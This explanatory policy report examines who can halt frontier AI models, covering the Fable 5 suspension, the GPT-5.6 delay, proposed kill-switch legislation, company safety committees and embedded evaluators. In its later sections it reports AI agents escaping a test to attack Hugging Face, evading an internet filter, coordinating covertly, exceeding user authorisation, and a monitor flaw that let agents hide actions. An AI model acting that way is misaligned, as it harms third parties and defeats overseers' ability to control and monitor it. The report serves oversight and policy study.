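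A minister could use such a score much as Amsterdam's alderman used error rates, without knowing how the safeguards work. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would apply to, so they have an interest in setting a high bar for government action. An independent tester would need to be able to check both the scale and the scores.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

Fable 5 was still offline when the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI staggered the release in late June and made the model generally available on 9 July. According to Perez, the government relied on voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year.

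OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request to delay its models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), by an AI policy consultant, suggests that the companies probably decided resisting the government would hurt them more than complying. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best products within hours of receiving a letter. If this affected OpenAI's decision, the directive to Anthropic made a voluntary request much harder to refuse.

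The table applies Perez's four questions about stopping a machine to both cases.

| Question | Anthropic's suspension | OpenAI's delay |
|---|---|---|
| What could be halted? | Access to two models already in use, but only for everyone at once | The general release of a new model |
| Who could halt it? | The Commerce Department, by an export-control directive | OpenAI, at the government's request |
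| On what evidence? | A report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards | Cybersecurity concerns, with no published finding |
| Whose knowledge counted? | Amazon's researchers raised the alarm, officials ordered the stop, and CAISI tested the fix | Officials made the request, and outsiders could not see whose advice they used |

Both stops were technically easy. Anthropic could withdraw its models within hours because they run on servers that it or its business partners control, whereas San Francisco's firefighters could not move a stalled taxi. Delaying GPT-5.6 was easier still, because few people depended on it yet. The weaknesses were in the evidence and in who had standing. Anthropic knew a great deal about its model but had no formal way to contest the decision, and its customers had no say.

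The OpenAI delay was milder than the Anthropic suspension and resembles a power to postpone. Selected organisations could use GPT-5.6 before the public so that defenders could prepare. Roughly 100 organisations had such access by August, but De Mooy points out that nobody has published the criteria for selection. A small security firm that was not selected had no rule to cite when asking for access, even if its larger competitors were already using the model.

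### Control passes from CAISI to the security agencies

Before the executive order, CAISI was the government's main point of contact for testing frontier models. By May 2026 it had voluntary agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. It belongs to the Commerce Department, a civilian body that deals with business, and it could publish its assessments.

The order put security officials in charge. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency were to design the tests and the voluntary framework together. The order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role in that work, and did not list it among those the NSA's director must consult when deciding which models are covered. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models, according to De Mooy.

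Both CAISI and the NSA are technical authorities, so the change did not transfer power from experts to politicians. The NSA is well qualified for the work because it knows how foreign governments attack computer networks and can compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence that a civilian tester may not have. However, it also carries out its own cyber operations, which gives it an interest in what the models can do as well as in how dangerous they are.

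General authorities outside the executive branch lost more. A member of Congress could read a CAISI report and ask why the government had or had not acted on it. With those reports gone and the new tests classified, most members would have to rely on the administration's summary, much as Australian ministers relied on their departments during Robodebt.

CAISI kept part of its role. Its researchers tested Anthropic's fix in June, and its parent department, Commerce, had issued the directive. The result was an odd division of power in which the NSA decided which models deserved special attention, while Commerce held the only legal tool that officials had used to stop one.

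### The secret framework

The officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework for companies that volunteer their models. CBS News (2026) reported that they finished it in August but that the White House had still not released it on 10 September. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A lawsuit seeks the framework's release.

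Conner lists basic facts that outsiders do not know, including which models the framework covers and who is allowed to read it. It is also unclear whether participating companies may still share their models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the groups that spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and an American rule against sharing would remove one of the few skilled testers independent of the US government.

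### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the other members. The outside participants include David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

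The Force's four leaders are mostly general authorities. According to the biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, all four trained as lawyers. Clayton also has an engineering degree and once chaired the financial markets regulator, while Kupor helped build a large venture capital firm. Michael, who has the most technical post, is one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. None of the biographies mentions experience testing AI models, so the Force will depend on specialists elsewhere.

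Trump has not said what powers the Super Intelligence Force will have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Its known tasks are to coordinate and advise. The Hindustan Times, citing a Wall Street Journal report on the charter, writes that the Force will review AI risks and how the government receives reports of hacks and other incidents. It will recommend how to improve the federal response under existing law, leaving industry as the main manager of risk. Nothing announced so far would let the Force suspend a model, though several members run departments or agencies with their own powers.

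The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* explains, and has 120 days to produce its report. Counted from the announcement, that makes it due on 1 February 2027. The administration can then extend the Force's work or transfer its functions to an agency. In December its officials met AI companies to discuss the next steps under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on self-policing, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*

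Trump has asked the Force both to keep America ahead in AI and to protect the public. Clayton sees little conflict between these aims, because he thinks a country that falls behind faces greater risks from its adversaries. But they would conflict if testers found a fault in the leading American model. The chief AI officers in federal agencies have a similar problem, since they must promote the technology they oversee.

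### State offices that receive reports

Unlike the federal government, California and New York have published laws that require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. Under California's SB 53, the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, they go to an office within the Department of Financial Services. The Office of Emergency Services knows about disasters and the Department of Financial Services about banks, but neither has long experience with frontier models.

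According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the two laws and a similar one in Illinois also protect whistleblowers and require developers to be open about how they manage risks. These provisions don't include the power to stop a model. Perez finds that state AI laws create duties to report, assess or disclose but don't let officials interrupt a system.

If a developer tells California that it has lost control of one of its models, which is still running on outside servers, the emergency office can warn other agencies and prepare for the consequences, but it has to ask the developer or the federal government to halt the model. San Francisco's fire department was in much the same position when it sent the state its reports on driverless taxis. The incident laws at least give the state offices a legal right to the information, which the fire chief did not have.

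Such a law would also probably not have covered the June case. Nobody had shown that Fable 5 had caused harm or escaped control. Another company's researchers raised the alarm, and it reached federal officials without any incident for a state office to record.

### Official discretion or published rules

The best argument for leaving such decisions to officials' discretion is speed. Anthropic's models were offline within hours of the directive, whereas a national ban under the EU's AI Act could take months. If a weakness had let thousands of people attack hospitals or banks, few would have wanted the government to wait for a hearing.

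Some secrecy is also justified, because an official who describes a way past a model's safeguards may help others use it, and a company that knows the exact test questions can train its model to do well on them. De Mooy, who wants more openness, accepts that security review before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified.

She replies that governments have long combined secrecy with clear rules. American export controls once set public limits on encryption strength, measured by key length, so companies knew when they needed permission even though the government kept its assessment methods secret. She wants the same for frontier models, so that developers can predict before they finish training a model whether the government will want to review it.

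Finding something as easy to measure as a key is difficult. Lawmakers often use the amount of training computation. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall just below the 10²⁶ threshold in one of the federal bills but well above the EU's 10²⁵. With a little further training, it could make the model much better at cyberattacks and remain below the bill's threshold. De Mooy would use computation only to decide which models to examine, then test what they can do and watch for important changes after training.

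Her proposal also limits the length of each review. If the government had not finished by the deadline, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific law and gave their reasons. Unlike prior approval, this protects companies from endless delay, but it could also let a dangerous model out because a testing team was short of staff. Oakland's surveillance law handles this better, because the council still has to vote when its advisers miss their deadline.

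De Mooy would also require written reasons for every decision, a way to appeal to another part of government, and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. If the reviewers failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures could end their authority unless Congress renewed it. She points out that hospitals, banks and universities build services on these models. In June they learned that a government decision could remove a model without warning, and they could not predict when it would come back.

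The need for speed and secrecy justifies less than the government claimed in practice. Officials may need to act on the first evening without giving full reasons, but by the second week they have had time to write some down and to say what the company must do. They can also keep the details of a weakness secret while announcing that a review exists, when it must end and what they decided. There is therefore a stronger case for a fast emergency order with a time limit and a later check by someone else. One of the bills in Congress includes most of these features.

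### Two bills that would create a power to stop

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large providers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary. The table compares the two bills with the June directive.

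| | June directive | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Department | Homeland Security | Commerce Secretary |
| Trigger | A national security concern, without published details | A serious incident that has already happened | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Time limit | None made public | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
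| Conditions for return | None made public | None required | Stated in the order |
| Review | None made public | Petition to the department, then a federal appeals court | Hearing before officials, then the federal courts |

The Kill Switch Act would not have covered the Fable 5 case, which involved a weakness in the model's safeguards. Homeland Security could act only after an incident such as a model resisting shutdown, escaping its developer's control, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. This limit protects companies from orders based on speculation, but officials who saw a disaster coming would have to wait for a qualifying incident.

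A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not reply within five days, the petition would fail. The company could then go to court, but the order could continue indefinitely. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The department would have to audit the shutdown and report to Congress.

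The bill might not cover the best-known AI incident of the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, whereas this attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after the disclosure, but their draft is dated 13 July, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Lawmakers could include such incidents by covering tests that affect computers outside the company.

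The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before any harm occurred, but only if the Commerce Secretary found that a model could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model would also have to provide help beyond what is publicly available. If Anthropic was right that weaker public models could do the same things as Fable 5, the June evidence would not have met this requirement.

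Technical and general authorities would share oversight under the bill. The largest developers would have to hire government-licensed evaluators and give them continuing access to unredacted records. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who would decide whether to stop the model. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A politician would therefore make the decision based on an expert's finding, and a judge could review it. One clear weakness is that developers would hire their own evaluators, so Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the evaluators remain independent.

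The time limit alone would not have shortened the Fable 5 suspension. A provisional order on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, almost four weeks after the models came back. Anthropic would have gained a written explanation, a list of conditions and a right to have the order lifted once it met them. The bill would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But a future administration might cite a lesser national security ground and use export controls again.

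### The bills' prospects in December 2026

Neither bill had passed by early December. The Kill Switch Act was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wanted a vote before the current Congress ends in January, when any bill that has not passed will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, reports that in September Senator Rand Paul blocked fellow Republican John Kennedy's attempt to pass kill-switch legislation quickly in the Senate.

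The main difficulty with the FRONTIER Act is that it would limit state regulation. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors aimed this provision at laws such as SB 53 and RAISE. On 19 November Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, outlined a new version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes and that she might proceed without him. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

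Anthropic has asked Congress for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies and having developers coordinate checks as their models reach new levels of ability. Congress had enacted none of this by December. Perez points out that Amodei's plan covers how fast companies develop models but not who may stop one that is already running. The emergency powers in the two bills address that second question, so a law could combine them with Amodei's plan.

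Democrats will control both houses from January, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If all of them supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires. To override a veto by Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, they would need eleven Republican senators and as many as 31 Republicans in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks most strong AI bills would not get that many votes, but sees signs that bills on kill switches and compulsory incident reports might.

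## Company boards and safety committees at AI developers

Until Congress passes something like the Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act, the company that built a dangerous model will usually decide whether to hold it back. The board of directors has the final say within the company. Most directors come from business, law or government, so the board is a general authority that depends on the company's researchers to tell it what a model can do. The board can replace the chief executive, and at OpenAI a committee of directors can stop a release.

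### How a decision reaches OpenAI's board

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the business the foundation controls. The business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Most directors sit on both boards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and AI research. If OpenAI's researchers find that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computers, they compare their test results with those thresholds. Outside groups also test some models, but OpenAI describes their work as a supplement to its own evaluations.

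The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's safety leaders. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or someone he designates decides, so the group cannot block a release itself.

The last step is review by the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee. According to The Decoder, senior managers brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it can delay a release until they deal with its concerns. In 2024 its members were Zico Kolter, the chair and only AI researcher, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.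 Paul Christiano, who studies how to keep AI systems under human control, joined in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that have criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why.

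The committee's weakness is its dependence on managers for information. Its members work part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. When a lawyer in the Musk case asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, replied that the business "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a grantmaking organisation. If he meant this literally, the committee would have to rely mostly on information the business chose to provide.

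### What two attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and agreed not to block it in return for commitments about control and safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) strengthens OpenAI's safety committee.

On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only its mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits everyone, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety. It can order safeguards and halt a release even if the model is below the company's risk thresholds. This lets the committee act on other evidence, since a fixed threshold can miss a danger that nobody thought to measure.

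Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information the board gets about AI safety, as Fortune (2025) also reported. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year at least two directors, including Kolter, had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment would meet this requirement if he stays off the company's board.

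The nonprofit can also demand the staff, research and model access it reasonably needs for its mission. If the business disagrees about what is reasonable, the nonprofit board decides. The committee could use this provision to get its own technical staff, which would make it less dependent on the people it oversees.

The California attorney general can meet OpenAI's senior managers at least quarterly and must receive notice before the nonprofit materially changes the safety committee's authority. But the agreement does not require OpenAI to tell him when the committee delays a model or allows a risky one to proceed. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers starting a training run as well as releasing a model.

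### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Before these agreements, the nonprofit's board had used a much more drastic power, dismissing the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave the public few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

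Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that investigated for the new board attributed his removal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and found that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot weigh the evidence behind either account.

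The two accounts may differ less than they appear to. Directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about safety have a safety problem, even if no particular product has alarmed them. But dismissing Altman was a poor remedy. The directors had to convince employees and investors who liked working with him, but could not or would not share much evidence. A demand for documents, or a delay to one product until the documents arrived, would have been easier to defend.

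### The Hugging Face attack and the training pauses

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Some noticed in May that agents on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. The tools it normally uses to check models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

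Not For Private Gain assembled this timeline largely from press coverage and OpenAI's own reports, and could not establish whether anyone told the board's committee about the earlier failures. In the Robodebt case, Colleen Taylor saw the fault and wrote to the head of her department, whereas the responders at OpenAI judged on 27 June that they did not need to stop the test. A committee that can halt a release is little help if staff do not recognise a serious warning or are not required to pass it on.

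In August OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattack, the highest in its framework. The company paused some training and testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on models OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

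The evidence for this pause was fairly strong, since OpenAI had a preliminary finding about Astra and its models had already carried out an attack. The restart is harder to judge because nobody outside the company could compare it with a standard set in advance. The Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards before any model became critical, but OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. The company announced new safeguards and promised to revise the framework, so it was writing the conditions for restarting while the work was on hold.

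A second pause followed in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got around an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced it would also pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

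OpenAI announced both pauses, but it is not publicly known whether the committee ordered them, approved them or heard about them afterwards. The company said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

These pauses halted work already under way, which written policies seldom require. Perez finds that AI developers' safety frameworks commit them to delaying a launch but not to halting a model that is already running. Similarly, the agreement with California names halting a release as the strongest measure the committee can require and does not mention withdrawing a model from customers. The committee might claim that power under its general authority to order safeguards, but it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

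### The model OpenAI shelved

In late September OpenAI also abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Such a model might, for example, change files that a user had asked it only to read.

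This was a sensible reason to delay, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can cause harm even if it is no better at hacking than earlier models. However, the public does not know how often the model overstepped, who made the final decision, or what OpenAI would have to show before releasing it.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a product while it was considering selling shares to the public counts against the idea that a company will always put revenue first. But another serious incident so soon after the one involving Hugging Face could have cost it more than a missed launch, so a board interested only in money might have made the same choice.

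### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic has also given a named specialist a formal part in decisions about its models. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. This resembles joint sign-off, but both people were senior managers of the same company.

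The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. They can therefore influence a decision through the directors they appoint, but they have no separate vote on a release. This makes them a more independent check than the managers, but a slower one. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

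In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety.

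Under Anthropic's old promise, a finding by its specialists that a model's safeguards were too weak was enough to require a pause. Under the new policy, someone must also judge how far ahead the company is, and a rival's progress can weaken the case for pausing even though the model is no safer. Anthropic's reasoning has some force, because if one careful company pauses, a less careful one may overtake it. But several close competitors could each use the same argument to keep going.

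Anthropic can still choose to pause its own testing and training. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests, it halted external tests of their cyber abilities and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Directors would depend less on their staff if someone else could look at the same evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed, who would work on its premises with access to its internal systems. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends that this work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear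 route for evaluators to escalate concerns.

In an earlier trial between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each of two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found serious problems, including a flaw that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information.

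OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms that Transluce published and on thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the other agreements.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on which employees they can interview |
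| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

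ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that evaluators will get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code and training data. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

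OpenAI can also ask for redactions. It may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports such a finding. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that someone had turned off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

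OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but a company could also use it to hide a fact that is embarrassing but harmless.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that employees help evaluators find what they have missed (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Three safety researchers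 whom OpenAI had recently dismissed went further, arguing that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI reportedly dismissed them for sharing information with outside researchers, and their dismissal could discourage other employees from speaking freely.

More time would also help outside investigators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that those who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

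The most valuable term for the board may be a less noticed one, under which Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. If Transluce has a dispute over access, it can also take that to the committee, directly if necessary. Kolter and his colleagues will therefore get an account of OpenAI's tests from people who do not report to its chief executive. However, as thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A director who wanted to know why nobody stopped the July tests would need such a check.

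### Audits under state law and the White House Accord

A company that invites an evaluator can end the relationship when the contract runs out. State audit laws aim for more lasting oversight. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers, so a developer there cannot opt out. California has a registry of auditors, which helps identify who is qualified to do the work. Neither these measures nor the states' incident-reporting laws include a power to stop a model.

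Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord asks each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). This could make something like OpenAI's committee normal across the industry, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

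OpenAI presents its four embedded projects as part of its commitments under the Accord. A narrow study that the company helped define could then count as an independent assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain from stricter requirements. Her question is still fair, because investors can compare a company's accounts with established accounting rules, whereas AI evaluators are still working out what a thorough assessment includes.

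### Whether a company board can be a public check

Critics doubt that directors with commercial duties can protect the public from their own company. OpenAI answers that its directors are legally required to set aside shareholders' interests when they decide on safety. This is demanding in practice, because the same directors also deal with revenue. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reports that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined in July 2026. Both sit on the nonprofit's board as well as the company's, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own compliance chief helps to provide.

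A director with such ties may still decide well. A bank that uses OpenAI's models has its own reasons to want them to be safe. Boards also have advantages over outside authorities, because they can act on a suspicion without proving that the company broke a law, and they can see a model months before any regulator does. Kolter's two delays are modest evidence that a committee with a specific power can use it without provoking the kind of revolt that followed Altman's dismissal.

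The more serious problem is that the public cannot see what the committee does. Amsterdam's alderman also had an interest in a project he had to judge, but he had to explain himself to an elected council, which could examine the pilot's results. OpenAI could come closer to this if the annual public report required by its agreement with California included how often the committee delayed or stopped a model, with a short reason for each decision. Even with dangerous details left out, the attorney general could ask about those decisions at the quarterly meetings.

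On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The defendants include the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee the business. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

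According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it had produced since July. No court has ruled on the allegations. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $200,000 for each defendant, although it might count them differently. Bonta also wants a court order forcing OpenAI to change how it works. If he wins one, a judge could require safeguards now left to the company and its board.
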